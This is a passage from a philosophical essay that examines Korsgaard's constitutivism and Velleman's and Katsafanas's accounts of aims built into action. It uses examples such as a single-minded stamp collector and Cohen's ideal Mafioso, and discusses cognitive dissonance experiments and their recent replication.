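Even a collector who values her own humanity might be indifferent to everyone else's. Korsgaard doesn't think consistency alone requires her to value theirs, even though it is the same feature. To be consistent, the collector must admit that Brenda's humanity is a source of reasons for Brenda, just as her own is for her, but she doesn't have to share Brenda's reasons.

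Nagel's commentary on the lectures made a similar point. A principle can be general without being moral, since an egoist may hold that everyone has reason to look after their own interests. Nagel also thought that appealing to identity misdescribes moral people. Someone who accepts death rather than betray his friends to killers is thinking about what would happen to his friends, and Nagel thought it belittles him to say that he is preserving his conception of himself. Korsgaard could answer that his identity explains why their lives give him a reason, and need not be what he has in mind. Allan Gibbard, reviewing the lectures in 1999, also doubted that consistency in how one lives must lead to morality. He imagined a Caligula whose sole aim was to maximise the suffering of others, and found nothing incoherent in him.

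Korsgaard fills the gap with a different argument, which denies that reasons are private. She borrows from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that nobody could have a language that was in principle impossible to communicate. Suppose you have a sensation you can't describe even as a tickle or an itch, and you call it S. If S is just whatever makes you feel like saying "S", you can never use the word wrongly. But a word that nobody could misuse has no meaning, because giving a word a meaning means laying down how one ought to use it. Korsgaard thinks of this as a relation between someone who makes a law and someone who obeys it but could have disobeyed. She argues that reasons have the same structure. The thinking self lays down what the acting self is to do, and any way I can bind myself must also be a way I could bind you.

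She supports this with everyday examples. If someone tells you to picture a yellow spot, you will find it hard not to, and if you picture a pink one, you have made a mistake. If someone calls your name in the street, you can walk on, but you will be ignoring her and will probably feel that you owe her an excuse. When a student comes to a teacher's door and they settle on three o'clock tomorrow, they seem to reach one decision together, rather than each consulting private reasons and announcing results that happen to match.

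In her main example, a stranger is tormenting you, and you ask how he would like it if someone did that to him. Korsgaard says he will realise that he would resent it as well as dislike it, and would think the other person had an obligation to stop. That obligation would come from his own objection, which he would make simply as a person, as "just someone". But you are just someone too, so your objection obligates him. He could resist only by hearing your words as noise, which nobody can do with a language he knows.

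An egoist can grant nearly all of this. Reasons may be shareable, in that anyone can understand and even adopt them, without everyone already sharing them. The tormentor understands his victim's words perfectly, and if he is a sadist, he may take the cries as a sign that he is succeeding. Korsgaard concedes in a note that, strictly speaking, the demands of others are only what Kant called incentives, which come up automatically as candidates for being reasons, as our own inclinations do. But the collector can turn down a candidate, as she did with the forgery.

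Beyleveld adds that the question is why the tormentor should accept the moral law, and the appeal to Wittgenstein only helps him apply it. If he already accepts that people have a claim on him merely because they are human, hearing his victim speak may force him to admit that the victim is human. When he is unsure whether something is an agent, Beyleveld prefers an argument from caution. If I treat something as an agent and it isn't one, I have violated no agent's rights, whereas the opposite mistake may wrong someone.

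How far the argument extends also depends on what exactly I value. Korsgaard thinks it extends to other animals, because a human being has an animal nature and must value that too, and because an animal's cries, like a person's words, are not mere noise. But someone might value her animal nature only as the animal nature of a rational being, which would give a dog no claim on her. The collector can make a similar restriction one stage earlier, by saying that she values humanity only as the source of *her* reasons. Korsgaard needs to show that this restriction is a mistake, but the argument about language shows at most that other people can understand it.

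Even if the argument succeeded, the duty it established might be owed to oneself rather than to other people. Suppose the collector spares Brenda because she values her own humanity and would fail herself otherwise. Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, compares this with promising yourself to smile at strangers. If you scowl at one, you break a promise that concerned him, but you didn't owe it to him. Korsgaard raised this objection against Gewirth and thought that her appeal to public reasons answered it. Samuel doubts that it does, and cites Tarasenko-Struc's complaint that on Korsgaard's view other people have authority over us only because we grant it to them. Drawing on Fichte and Hegel, Samuel suggests that someone can be an agent only by recognising other agents and being recognised by them.

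Beyleveld denies that Gewirth's argument has this fault. Brenda can release the collector from the duty by consenting to the interference, whereas the stranger can't release you from your private resolution. This suggests that the duty is owed to Brenda. Whoever is right, the worry matters more to the theory of morality than to the criticism of ends. If a critic could show that the collector must not rob Brenda because she would be failing herself, that would be an internal criticism of the robbery, even if it is a rather odd account of why the robbery is wrong.

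### The ideal Mafioso

G. A. Cohen, who also commented on the lectures, asked what Korsgaard could say to an idealised Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. Sometimes the code requires something hideous and he is tempted to back out, but he makes himself do it because he couldn't live with himself otherwise. He has stepped back from an impulse, consulted his practical identity and rejected the impulse, just as Korsgaard says a moral person does.

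Korsgaard accepted that the Mafioso's obligation is in a sense real, since "it is the endorsement that does the normative work". She declined to reply that he only feels obligated, which she called an "easy way out". But she thought that if he kept asking why being strong and honourable matters, he would find that it depends on the value of his humanity. That would commit him to valuing humanity in general, and he would have to give up being a Mafioso.

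In a related objection, Cohen argued that if the Mafioso makes his own law, he can presumably repeal it, and a law he can repeal at will hardly binds him. Korsgaard answered that he needs a reason to change his mind. Someone who changed it with every new impulse would not have a mind to change, only a succession of impulses. Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, finds this reply insufficient by itself, because a man who can adopt new principles can also supply himself with new reasons. He thinks the real constraint in Korsgaard's theory is psychological. When the Mafioso has to act, he already has impulses and identities that he can't replace on the spot.

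But if they are already there, so are his reasons for murder. In Kant's theory, a man who decides to kill must at that moment will a universal principle of killing, and the contradiction in willing it is an obstacle to his decision. Korsgaard's Mafioso adopted his principle years ago. On Velleman's reading he doesn't need to will it again, so the contradiction applies to his being the sort of man who has such reasons rather than to the act of killing.

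Velleman calls the resulting view "concessive Kantianism". On this view, a wrongdoer is always irrational, but each wrong act need not go against the balance of his reasons. Velleman compares him to someone who wants both great wealth and a simple life of reflection. Even if this person weighs the considerations on each side flawlessly every day, there is something irrational about being so divided. The Mafioso is divided between his code and his humanity, so he has reason to become someone else, which takes time. He might also drop his gun and walk away for good. Velleman thinks this would be irrational by the Mafioso's present reasons but would leave him more rational than before. The Mafioso could do it by briefly pretending that he is only a human being deciding from scratch what to be.

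Velleman says he doesn't know whether Korsgaard intended this. Defenders of a stricter reading answer that the Mafioso has stopped reflecting too soon. On their view, his code seems to give him reasons only because he hasn't asked what supports it, and if he would abandon it on further reflection, it was never a good enough reason to pull the trigger. This reading fits Korsgaard's insistence that he should keep asking, but it fits less well with her willingness to call his obligation real in the meantime.

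On both readings, his devotion to the code conflicts with something he can't help being committed to, so an outsider can criticise him for it by his own standards. Velleman's reading has an advantage here, because the criticism applies to the code itself and doesn't require each murder to be a mistake in reasoning.

Both readings, however, need the fifth and sixth steps. The Mafioso could probably accept the fifth, since his code already requires him to respect himself, though not people outside the organisation. If one of his victims asks how he would like it, he may say that he would hate it without accepting that his attacker would have an obligation to stop. He may believe that a man who can't defend himself deserves what he gets, and be ready to apply this to himself when he is old and slow. Korsgaard's argument relied on the tormentor's own resentment to show that he was obligated,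 so it doesn't work on a man who would respond to defeat with fury and shame but no sense of injustice.

### Korsgaard's later view of what Kant had to prove

In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard (2024) returns to why the categorical imperative binds anyone. Kant thought it needed a special justification, or "deduction", and that the instrumental principle didn't. If you exercise to be healthy, your desire for health seems to supply the motive, but nothing comparable seems to supply a motive for keeping a promise.

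Korsgaard argues that this contrast is a mistake. Wanting to be healthy may cause you to want to exercise, but it doesn't require you to exercise. The requirement comes from *willing* to be healthy, that is, from setting yourself to bring it about, and it holds for every rational being who wills an end. The instrumental principle therefore doesn't depend on any desire. It comes from the nature of action, because to act is to make yourself the cause of something. The requirement to act on a law of your own also comes from the nature of action. Following the instrumental principle makes an agent effective, and acting on her own law makes the effects hers. Korsgaard concludes that the second requirement is no more mysterious than the first.

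In the lectures, Korsgaard began with a mind that can step back from its desires and needs a reason to go forward, and she reached morality through practical identity and the publicity of reasons. The later paper begins instead with what makes something an action, and uses neither idea. Its view is more thoroughly constitutivist, since it treats both principles as standards that belong to acting as such.

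The gap Korsgaard identified in 1992 remains, though. She says Kant still had to prove the connection between autonomy and morality, namely that the principles we ought to take as our laws are those we would take to be laws for anyone in our circumstances. The paper sets out what would follow if that connection holds, but doesn't argue for it. Even a law for anyone in our circumstances might fall short of the moral law, since the egoist is happy for everyone in his position to do as he does, and the Mafioso doesn't ask to be exempt from his code. In the years between, Korsgaard developed another route from acting to morality by asking what it takes for an agent to be a single agent.

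## Action as self-constitution, and how bad action is possible

A collector who raises her arm at an auction may be bidding, which is something she does, or having a cramp, which is something that happens to her, and the two may look the same. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard looks for the source of moral standards in this difference. She holds that a movement is an action only if it comes from the agent as a whole, and that an agent is a whole only if she governs herself by the right kind of principle. Korsgaard had already set out the core of the argument in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (1999).

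### The city and the soul

Philosophers often picture reason and passion as two forces fighting for control of a person. Korsgaard calls this the combat model and thinks it leaves out the person. If her actions are just the outcome of the fight, they are no more hers than her blushes are. If she chooses which side should win, we need to know who is choosing. She might prefer reason because it is more reliable, but comparing them this way is already reasoning, so it is hard to see how she could ever choose passion.

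Korsgaard prefers a model from Plato's *Republic*, which compares the soul to a city with a constitution. Suppose the people of a city ask for a road. The rulers decide whether to build it, and their officers carry out the decision. In a person, appetite makes a proposal, reason accepts or rejects it, and spirit (the part of us that gets angry or indignant) carries out reason's decision despite fear or distraction. A constitution lets the city act as one agent. If a Spartan attacks an Athenian, Sparta has gone to war only if the attacker was a soldier following his rulers' orders. Similarly, a raised arm is the collector's action only if it comes from her procedure for deciding. Reason's decisions count as hers because her constitution gives reason the job of deciding, so she need not think that she *is* her reason.

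Some critics object that desires from outside reason could have no bearing on what reason should decide. Pendlebury, in *The Kantian's Desire*, replies that reason can give desires a bearing on the decision even if it didn't produce them. Similarly, a constitution can give a petition a bearing on a government's decision even though it didn't produce the petition.

In the *Republic*, Socrates supports the comparison by arguing that a gang of thieves who cheated each other could never carry out a robbery. He thinks injustice has the same effect inside one person, so a completely unjust person couldn't do anything at all. He defines justice as each part doing its own work and not taking over another's. Korsgaard finds this definition less odd than it sounds. If the constitution requires the legislature's agreement to go to war, a president who goes to war without it acts unjustly, by usurping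 the legislature's role.

Katsafanas reconstructs the argument that she builds on this model roughly as follows.

1. A movement is an action only if it is attributable to the agent as a unified whole.
2. It is attributable to her as a whole only if the principle she acts on unifies her.
3. Different principles unify her to different degrees. "I'll act on my strongest desire" does so to one degree and "I'll do the honourable thing" to another.
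4. Only the categorical imperative, which requires her to act on principles that she can will as universal laws, unifies her fully.
5. The categorical imperative therefore governs every action, and this is part of what makes something an action.

### Can anyone will an act just this once?

Korsgaard's main argument for the categorical imperative is that what she calls particularistic willing is impossible. Someone who willed in this way would decide how to act on one occasion and take the decision to imply nothing about any other.

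Korsgaard allows principles to be narrow. The collector may buy a stamp because it is rare, cheap and missing from her set, and pass over an equally rare one because it is torn. An agent also doesn't have to think of every exception in advance. Someone may decide to become a doctor because she wants to, without considering what would happen if everybody wanted to. When a friend points out that the plan makes sense only if society needs doctors, she can add that to her principle. Korsgaard calls such a principle "provisionally universal". It covers every case of its kind unless there is a good reason for it not to, and anyone who holds it is committed to revising it when she meets an exception. A particularistic willer has no such commitment, because she takes her reason to apply only to the case at hand.

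Suppose the collector wants to bid and also wants to go home, and she chooses to bid. Korsgaard argues that to regard the choice as her own, she must identify with the principle on which she made it. Otherwise the principle would be a third force that happened to side with bidding, and she would only be watching the fight. But if it applied to nothing except this urge on this occasion, identifying with it would be no different from identifying with the urge. A moment later she would have to identify with another one. She would be "a mere heap" of impulses, with nobody there to do any willing. (Someone who always does whatever she feels like avoids this, because she has a principle about all her inclinations.)

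Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, doubts that this argument works. He borrows a case from Frankfurt, in which a mother concludes that she ought to give up her child for adoption but cannot bring herself to sign the papers. She hasn't changed her mind about the reasons. She sides with her desire to keep this child, but she needn't want other mothers, or herself in some future case, to act on similar desires. Garnett sees no reason to deny that she acts.

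Korsgaard had tried to rule out such cases in a footnote. If the mother thinks "I am the one who acts on *that* desire", but can't regard it as a desire of any particular kind, then "that desire" can only mean the one she is acting on now, and the thought is empty. Garnett replies that people can recognise something as one of a kind and still want only that one. A child knows that his blanket is a blanket but will refuse another exactly like it. Korsgaard could say that the mother has a principle she can't put into words. Perhaps she does, but her refusal to sign seems to be her own either way.

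Even if the argument works, it establishes very little. A person satisfies the categorical imperative in this sense as long as she acts on what she takes to be reasons, which the collector does constantly. Korsgaard herself says that the argument of the 1999 article doesn't establish that we must act morally. As in her lectures, she treats the moral law as a further requirement.

### A leaking roof and a blocked view

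Korsgaard compares acting with building a house to explain what kind of fault a bad action has. A house with a leaking roof is a bad house, but a mansion that blocks the whole neighbourhood's view of a lake may be bad for the neighbours without being a bad house. If you don't mind annoying the neighbours, you can ignore their view. But you can't sensibly ask why a house should keep out the rain, because if you ignore that standard completely, whatever you build won't be a house. Korsgaard calls something defective if it falls short of a standard like this.

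To show that the collector's end makes her defective as an agent, a critic would have to show that the principle on which she pursues it can't unify her. Calling stamps trivial doesn't show this. The principle might fail because her devotion would collapse under enough temptation or, if full unity requires the moral law, because she would rob Brenda, the dealer, to get a stamp. If no temptation could break her devotion and she would give up the stamp rather than rob anyone, Korsgaard's argument gives no grounds for calling her defective as an agent, however narrow her life.

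### If every action meets the standard

A house with a leaking roof is still a house, but it is less obvious that a defective action is still an action. According to Socrates, a completely unjust person can't do anything. Kant sometimes seems to say that only action under the categorical imperative is free, in which case wrongdoing is just behaviour that our inclinations cause. Cohen's Mafioso would then never have murdered anybody. Forces inside him would have led to someone's death, but it would be hard to hold him responsible.

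Peter Railton raised a general version of this problem in 1997. If every action has a certain feature, and having that feature is what makes an action succeed as an action, then every action succeeds and nobody can act badly.

Douglas Lavin's *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error* (2004) deals with a related question, which is whether a principle can be a norm for someone who couldn't violate it. Korsgaard had used this idea against Humeans, when she argued that a principle Howard couldn't violate couldn't guide him. If nobody can violate the categorical imperative and still be acting, her own principle seems to have the same flaw. (The demand that violations be possible needs careful handling, since we may want to say that a perfectly rational being, who would never go wrong, is still under norms.)

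Korsgaard thinks the difficulty of explaining bad action is the main reason to accept her theory. The difficulty arises because the standard belongs to action itself, which she thinks is also why no agent can set the standard aside.

One reply, which Katsafanas gives on behalf of constitutivists in general, is that an agent can aim at a standard without meeting it. Bad action is then the same activity as good action, done badly. You are playing chess if you try for checkmate, even if you lose. Korsgaard says similarly that even the most dishonest and clumsy builder is trying to build a good house, because there is no other way to try to build a house.

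This works well for people who mean to act rightly and get it wrong, but the Mafioso isn't trying to respect his victims. The dishonest builder is a doubtful case too, since he may want the house to stand only until the buyer has paid. It isn't clear why partly aiming at a standard should commit anyone to meeting it in full. Korsgaard can say that the Mafioso is trying to govern himself and does it badly, but she then needs to explain how someone can govern himself badly and still be governing himself.

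### Ruling oneself badly

Korsgaard's simplest example comes from Jane Austen's *Emma*. Whenever Harriet has an important decision to make, she asks Emma what to do and then does it. Formally, Harriet still makes up her own mind, and her actions are her own because she chooses to follow Emma's advice. But she governs herself poorly, because she lets somebody else supply the law. Korsgaard thinks people who follow their inclinations without much reflection similarly let desire supply the law.

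Plato gives a fuller account, with four bad constitutions. A timocratic person lives by honour. She does well until the right thing looks dishonourable, as when surrendering would be better for her city. An oligarchic person lives by prudence and represses her expensive desires because they are unprofitable, so a strong enough temptation may overwhelm her. A democratic person gives each desire its turn. Korsgaard's example is Jeremy, a student who sits down to revise for an exam, feels restless and goes for a walk. He goes into a shop for a book he saw in the window, but before he finds it a friend invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he leaves before the beer comes, and at home his head hurts too much to study. In the fourth constitution, tyranny, one obsession rules everything else.

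With luck, the first three people could get through life without falling apart, and one might ask what is wrong with that. Korsgaard answers that nobody can choose to be unified only on condition that things go well. She gives the example of someone who has committed herself to justice but betrays a fugitive under torture. Her commitment was real, and she failed to keep it. But she could not have committed herself to justice *except under torture*, since that would not be a commitment to justice. Likewise, you can't decide to be a person who falls apart, though you may turn out to be one. That seems right, but a prudent person decides to be prudent, not to fall apart under temptation, and she may reasonably expect to stay unified.

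Garnett argues that Korsgaard has changed the subject. According to her argument against willing an act just this once, an agent either identifies with some principle of choice or is a heap of impulses, with nothing in between. To allow for degrees, Korsgaard turns from whether someone has a constitution to how good it is. But showing that an agent must be unified in one sense doesn't show that she must be unified in another. Every constitution must have some kind of unity, yet nobody thinks a republic's constitution is defective merely because it deliberately divides power among several institutions.

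He also asks in what sense Jeremy lacks unity, since Jeremy consistently follows his principle of acting on his strongest desire all evening. A just person could have the same evening. Suppose the book is a rare edition Jeremy has long wanted to give his father, and he is in love with the friend who invites him for a beer. He might sensibly put off studying for the book, then risk losing the book for the friend, and still go home with a headache and nothing done.

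The objection in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action* (Pauer-Studer, 2017) is more serious, because it concerns the foundation of the theory. To justify morality, Korsgaard follows Kant in holding that a free will is a will under the categorical imperative. To explain wrongdoing, she says that a person can freely govern himself by some other law, such as honour or obsession. If the categorical imperative is what makes a will free, nobody can freely replace it with another law. But if people can, being free doesn't commit them to morality.

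Korsgaard could avoid the contradiction by using her distinction between the categorical imperative and the moral law. The Mafioso's code is a universal law that he gives himself, so he satisfies the categorical imperative, but he acts badly because he violates the moral law. This seems to be the best way to explain how bad action is possible. However, the argument about willing an act just this once then doesn't support the moral law, so Korsgaard needs a separate argument that every agent is subject to it.

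Pauer-Studer would solve the problem by making the categorical imperative constitutive of the practice of morality, not of agency. If you move a pawn crosswise once, your opponent will correct you, but if you keep doing it, you have stopped playing chess with him. Similarly, someone can break a moral rule and remain a moral agent, while someone who rejects the basic rules altogether stops being a moral agent but still acts. She thinks we all have reason to take part in the practice, because otherwise we would be at the mercy of other people's arbitrary wills. This account easily allows for evil action, but it gives up the claim that the collector is under the moral law merely because she acts.

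### The nobleman's two selves

Korsgaard also argues that an agent needs the moral law in order to be unified. Suppose two people want the same object, and each thinks he has a reason to shoot the other for it. If reasons are private, each can admit that the other's reason is as good as his own and still try to shoot first, so the two are at war. Korsgaard thinks the same conflict can arise within one person over time.

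Korsgaard uses Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman, a socialist who plans to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it. He expects to grow conservative with age, so he signs a contract now that gives the land away. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he later asks her to. Korsgaard argues that he treats his older self's reasons as mere obstacles and is therefore at war with himself. In her view, to be a single agent over time, he must regard reasons as public, with a force that can extend from one self to another and from one person to another.

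Garnett answers that private reasons can unify a person just as well. The nobleman's socialism could be the belief that each nobleman ought to give his land to his own serfs. This belief gives other people no reason to help his serfs, but it applies to him at sixty as much as at twenty-five, so he can judge his older self by it. Even a virtuous person might have to plot against her future self if she had good evidence that her character would decline. The collector could believe that every collector ought to look after her own albums. That would connect her present self to her future self without giving her any reason to care about Brenda's albums.

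### The tyrant and the collector

Tyranny seems the closest of Plato's four bad constitutions to the collector's. Johnstone, in *Tyrannized Souls*, argues that a single, persistent and powerful desire rules the tyrannical soul, and rejects readings that identify this desire with sexual desire or a lust for power. Korsgaard likewise describes the tyrant as the slave of one dominant obsession.

She concedes in a footnote that the tyrant's unity doesn't depend on luck, so he lacks the defect that the other three share. She follows Plato in calling his condition a kind of madness. She imagines that he relates to his obsession as a psychotic relates to a delusion. He can organise everything else around it, but he loses his grip on reality. She says that this is only a sketch, and that her argument needs a fuller account of why such a person can't hold himself together.

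It fits some obsessives, such as a man who believes every dealer in Europe is hiding the same stamp from him. But losing touch with reality would make the collector worse at collecting. She has to spot forgeries, judge prices and notice when Brenda is bluffing, so her end gives her a reason to keep her beliefs accurate. The tyrant's fault may instead be losing sight of what else is worth caring about, but the collector could recognise that as a fault only if she already thought something else was worth caring about.

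Pauer-Studer points out that evil often involves careful reflection and planning, and that people committed to it may be well unified. Garnett notes that the tyrant is more firmly committed to his end than a just person is to hers, since she will reconsider her commitments when circumstances change. Rose-Barry (2017) argues in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls* that Korsgaard's account can't accommodate evil actions and evil people. Korsgaard faces a similar difficulty with egoists. Several people told her that someone who set out to satisfy his own interests over a whole lifetime would stay unified, unlike Plato's oligarch. She granted that her own remarks suggest this, and said a full answer would have to examine whether rational egoism can be stated as a coherent principle.

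Plato's comparison suggests a better reply. A tyrant ignores the needs of the people in his city, and most obsessives have other wants that their obsession suppresses, such as a wish for company or for time with their children. A critic can point out this inner conflict without appealing to any standard of his own, though a Humean could do the same. But the collector has no other final ends. She sleeps so that she can be alert at the auction, and she befriends old men because they own albums. The example of Socrates' thieves shows the same limit. They have to deal fairly with one another to succeed, but they can still rob everyone else.

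## Aims found in every action: Velleman and Katsafanas

The collector's single-minded life is coherent enough that Korsgaard's standard gives a critic little basis for objecting to it. David Velleman and Paul Katsafanas look instead for an aim that every agent has whenever she acts, whatever else she wants.

### Knowing what you are doing

When the collector raises her arm at an auction, she doesn't have to watch her arm or study the auctioneer's expression to know that she is bidding. Velleman builds on Elizabeth Anscombe's idea that we know our own intentional actions in this immediate way. Katsafanas sets out Velleman's argument roughly as follows.

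1. If someone does something intentionally, she knows what she is doing, and she knows it without relying on observation.
2. The best explanation is that agents want to know what they are doing, and satisfy this desire by forming expectations about what they will do and then fulfilling them.
3. This desire is therefore among the causes of every action, and a movement that it played no part in causing would not be an action.
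4. So knowing what one is doing is a constitutive aim of action, as checkmate is of chess.
5. Aims give agents reasons. So every agent has reason to act in ways that help her know what she is doing.

The second step, a surprising one, is that wanting to know what you are doing influences what you do. Suppose you'd like some coffee. You will know what you are doing if you go to the kitchen and pour a cup, but not if you pour the whole pot down the sink, so wanting to know inclines you towards the cup. Once you expect to pour it, you have an additional motive to do so, because doing anything else would surprise you. The expectation therefore tends to make itself true, and you don't need to observe what you are doing because you already knew what you were about to do.

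Velleman thinks that knowing what you are doing includes having some idea of why. For him, a reason for an action is a rationale in light of which the action makes sense to the person doing it. The rationale can be that the action gets you something you want, that you are angry and this is how an angry person would act, or that the action continues a story you have been telling about yourself.

Velleman found a precursor of this view in the American psychologist Prescott Lecky's posthumous book *Self-Consistency* (1945). Lecky described an intelligent pupil who goes on misspelling words despite years of extra tuition. The boy has accepted that he is a poor speller, and Lecky thought he misspells words for the same reason that he refuses to be a thief, which is to be true to his idea of himself. Velleman thinks Lecky exaggerated, since bad spelling and honesty have many causes, but he hopes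 that a wish to make sense to oneself is among them.

### Ends that make no sense

Brenda, the stamp dealer, has avoided crowds and arguments for thirty years. Suppose she suddenly wants to be mayor for its own sake. She can't say what attracts her to it, and whenever she asks a stranger for a vote, she wonders why she is doing it. By Velleman's standard, her own desire to understand what she does gives her a reason to give up the campaign.

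She could also look for an explanation. Perhaps the council plans to close the market where she has her stall, and she is angrier about it than she had realised. Velleman thinks that fitting our behaviour to our idea of ourselves and fitting that idea to our behaviour are two phases of one activity, so his standard doesn't always favour the settled character over the new end. But the explanation should be true. If Brenda invents a flattering story about a lifelong love of public service, she may feel that she understands herself when she doesn't.

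The verdict also depends on who the agent is. Velleman borrows an example from the psychologist Joseph Nuttin, in which a son wants to go on holiday with his friends and considers lying to his parents because his father would object. If the boy can't fit the lie into his conception of himself, his need to understand himself counts against it. Practical reason allows the lie if he can fit it in, which should be easy if he already thinks of himself as a resourceful liar.

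In *How We Get Along*, Velleman compares people to improvising actors who play themselves. An actor can't make sense of a scene alone, because what it makes sense for her to do depends on what everyone else is doing. People who live together therefore need shared scenarios, such as haggling or apologising, so that each can see what the others are doing. It is also hard to improvise with someone whose word means nothing. Velleman thinks that this need to make sense to one another gives a shared way of life something like the shape of a morality. He doesn't expect to derive the whole of morality this way, and says that the norms he can derive "favor morality without requiring or guaranteeing it".

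Promises illustrate how this might work for one agent. Velleman considers two people who would each lose a little by helping the other, but would lose more if the other refused to help. They meet only once, and neither can punish the other for cheating. He argues that they can rationally agree to help and then keep the agreement. On his theory, someone who sincerely says she will help expects to help, so she would have trouble making sense of herself if she didn't. He doesn't claim that helping is rational apart from the agreement.

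### A dollar for a lie

Many philosophers doubt that people have a standing desire to understand themselves. In his 2000 essay "From Self Psychology to Moral Philosophy", Velleman cited experiments as evidence for this desire.

The most famous experiment comes from Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*. They had male students at Stanford spend half an hour putting spools on a tray and emptying it, and another half-hour turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next student that the tasks had been fun. Afterwards, an interviewer who didn't know what each student had been paid asked the students to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable).

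| Group (20 students in each) | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Told no lie | −0.45 |
| Lied for $20 | −0.05 |
| Lied for $1 | +1.35 |

(The researchers left out 11 other students. Most had become suspicious, refused the job or told the truth, and one demanded the next student's phone number so that he could ring her and explain.)

Velleman suggests that the students lied mainly because of the experimenter's authority, which people tend to underestimate. Those paid $20 thought that the money explained their lie. Those paid $1 didn't think the money was enough to explain it, so they came to believe that they had enjoyed the tasks. On this reading, they changed their minds so that their behaviour would make sense to them. But they may instead have wanted to avoid looking foolish for lying for a dollar. Velleman grants that this motive may have played a part, and looks for evidence that it can't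 explain.

More recent work has made the experiment weaker evidence than it was in 2000. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories. They tested a later version of the method, which varies how free people feel to refuse instead of how much they earn. In most of the laboratories, students wrote arguments for raising their own tuition fees. The experimenter told some of them to do it and reminded others that it was up to them. If Velleman's reading is right, the second group should have changed their minds more, because they couldn't explain their arguments by saying that someone had told them to write them.

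Students who felt freer to refuse did not support the policy more than the rest. Their average support was 2.60 on a nine-point scale, compared with 2.66. Students who had written about something else averaged 2.14, so arguing for the policy did make people a little more favourable, but they may have persuaded themselves with their own arguments. Vaidis and colleagues also found that, among students who felt freer to refuse, those who felt more conflicted while writing ended up less favourable to the policy. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people change their minds to relieve the conflict. In *When Replication Fails*, a reply to comments on the study, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) add that much of the older research used samples that were too small. Nobody in this project repeated the comparison between $1 and $20, so that result may still hold.

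Velleman's other evidence concerns what people do, which matters more for his theory. In a study by Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975), *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior*, adults repeatedly told some children that they *were* tidy and told others that they *should be* tidy. The first message reduced littering considerably more. In a second study, telling children that they were good at maths, or keen on it, improved their results more than telling them that they should be. But children rewarded for working on maths problems also did well, and children might simply enjoy living up to a compliment.

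A better test would show people acting in line with an unflattering view of themselves. In a 1962 experiment by Elliot Aronson and Carlsmith, people tried to pick out schizophrenics from photographs that in fact came from a Harvard yearbook, and the experimenters invented their scores. Some people were told they had failed many times in a row and then improved. When allowed to redo the last set, they changed more of their answers than people who were told they had failed throughout, as if they preferred to go on failing. Velleman reports that attempts to replicate this result have succeeded only occasionally, and he calls this line of research inconclusive.

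He puts more weight on studies of anger, an emotion few people regard as flattering. In a 1974 study, an experimenter had someone provoke the participants, who then exercised hard and had a chance to retaliate. Those who had to wait for their chance retaliated more intensely than those who got it straight after exercising. The researchers proposed that the exercise was still affecting the participants who waited after they had stopped noticing its effects, so they mistook their racing hearts for anger. This suggests that people act on the emotions they think they have, but it doesn't show that they do so in order to understand themselves.

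Even if all these experiments were sound, they would show that people often want to make sense to themselves, but for the theory to be true, this desire must be present in every action. Velleman says his arguments would still be interesting if human beings lacked the desire, because the arguments would show what an agent could be. But a critic couldn't then use them to tell the collector anything about her life.

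### Whims and villains

Suppose the collector jumps into a fountain on her way home from an auction. She has never done anything like it and can't say why she did it, but nobody pushed her and she knew she was jumping. Or suppose someone acts out of character on purpose, as people sometimes do, because she is tired of being predictable. Neither woman seems to be trying to understand herself.

Velleman can answer that wanting to be unpredictable for once is a good explanation, and that the collector learns something even from "I felt like it". When people have no idea why they did something, they often disown it. Velleman cites the psychologist Carl Rogers, who noticed that people say "I didn't know what I was doing" about behaviour that doesn't fit their idea of themselves.

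This reply makes his theory more believable but less useful to a critic. If "I felt like it" is enough, Brenda can say it about her campaign for mayor. If it isn't, Velleman has to say that the collector was trying to understand herself when she jumped and did it badly, and there is little sign that she was trying. Her decision to jump may have been enough for her to know that she was jumping, and she may have carried it out because she wanted to get wet. That would explain her knowledge without any desire for self-understanding, so our knowledge of what we are doing doesn't give enough support to the second step of Velleman's argument.

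Even if every agent does aim to understand itself, that aim may favour the wrong ends. Victor lends money to people who can't repay it, and enjoys frightening them. He knows he is cruel and thinks he knows why. He grew up with a cruel father, learned early that fear gets results, and finds other people's panic funny. One evening he feels unfamiliar pity for a debtor. Letting the man off would baffle him, while threatening the man's family would be in character. He might understand himself even better if he became crueller, since he finds his few decent habits hardest to explain.

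Velleman accepts that the process he describes can lead to immoral conduct. He cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Robin Vallacher gave people a dull clerical task and then suggested grander descriptions of it. People who came to think of the task as helping others preferred later chances to help, and those who came to think of it as getting ahead preferred chances to get ahead. Velleman concludes that his kind of moral philosophy must explain why it is more rational to think of oneself as honest than as dishonest, given that one will act accordingly.

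The comparison with actors suggests that Victor's way of life is flawed because he can't have many relationships in which both sides can say openly what they are doing. His debtors lie to him, and he probably has to lie to his neighbours. A kinder man would have less to hide and might find his dealings with people easier to understand.

That may be true of a villain who lives among decent people. But a debtor can understand a threat without approving of it, and Victor's associates may find him easier to deal with because they know what he will do. If they all live by the same code, they may be unable to make sense of kindness. This is compatible with Velleman's claim that practical reason merely favours morality, but it leaves a critic with no criticism that is certain to apply to Victor. Velleman's aim is also little help against the collector, since a woman who does everything for the sake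 of stamps is very easy to understand.

### Approval that survives the facts

In a 2013 book, Katsafanas replaces self-understanding with two aims, one of which he calls agential activity. Suppose you stop answering a friend's messages. You may have decided to end the friendship, or you may be avoiding her out of an anxiety you haven't noticed, while telling yourself you are busy. Katsafanas thinks you are active in the first case in a way you aren't in the second. On his definition, you are active in producing an action if you approve of it and would still approve if you knew more about the motives that led to it.

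Katsafanas argues that anyone who deliberates has this aim. When you deliberate, you take the outcome to settle what you will do. This involves judging one option preferable to the others, so you aim to do something you approve of. He thinks you also aim to do something you would still approve of if you learned what had influenced your deliberation. If the lawyer would be ashamed to learn that she burned the later will out of dislike for the nephew, she has failed at something she was trying to do.

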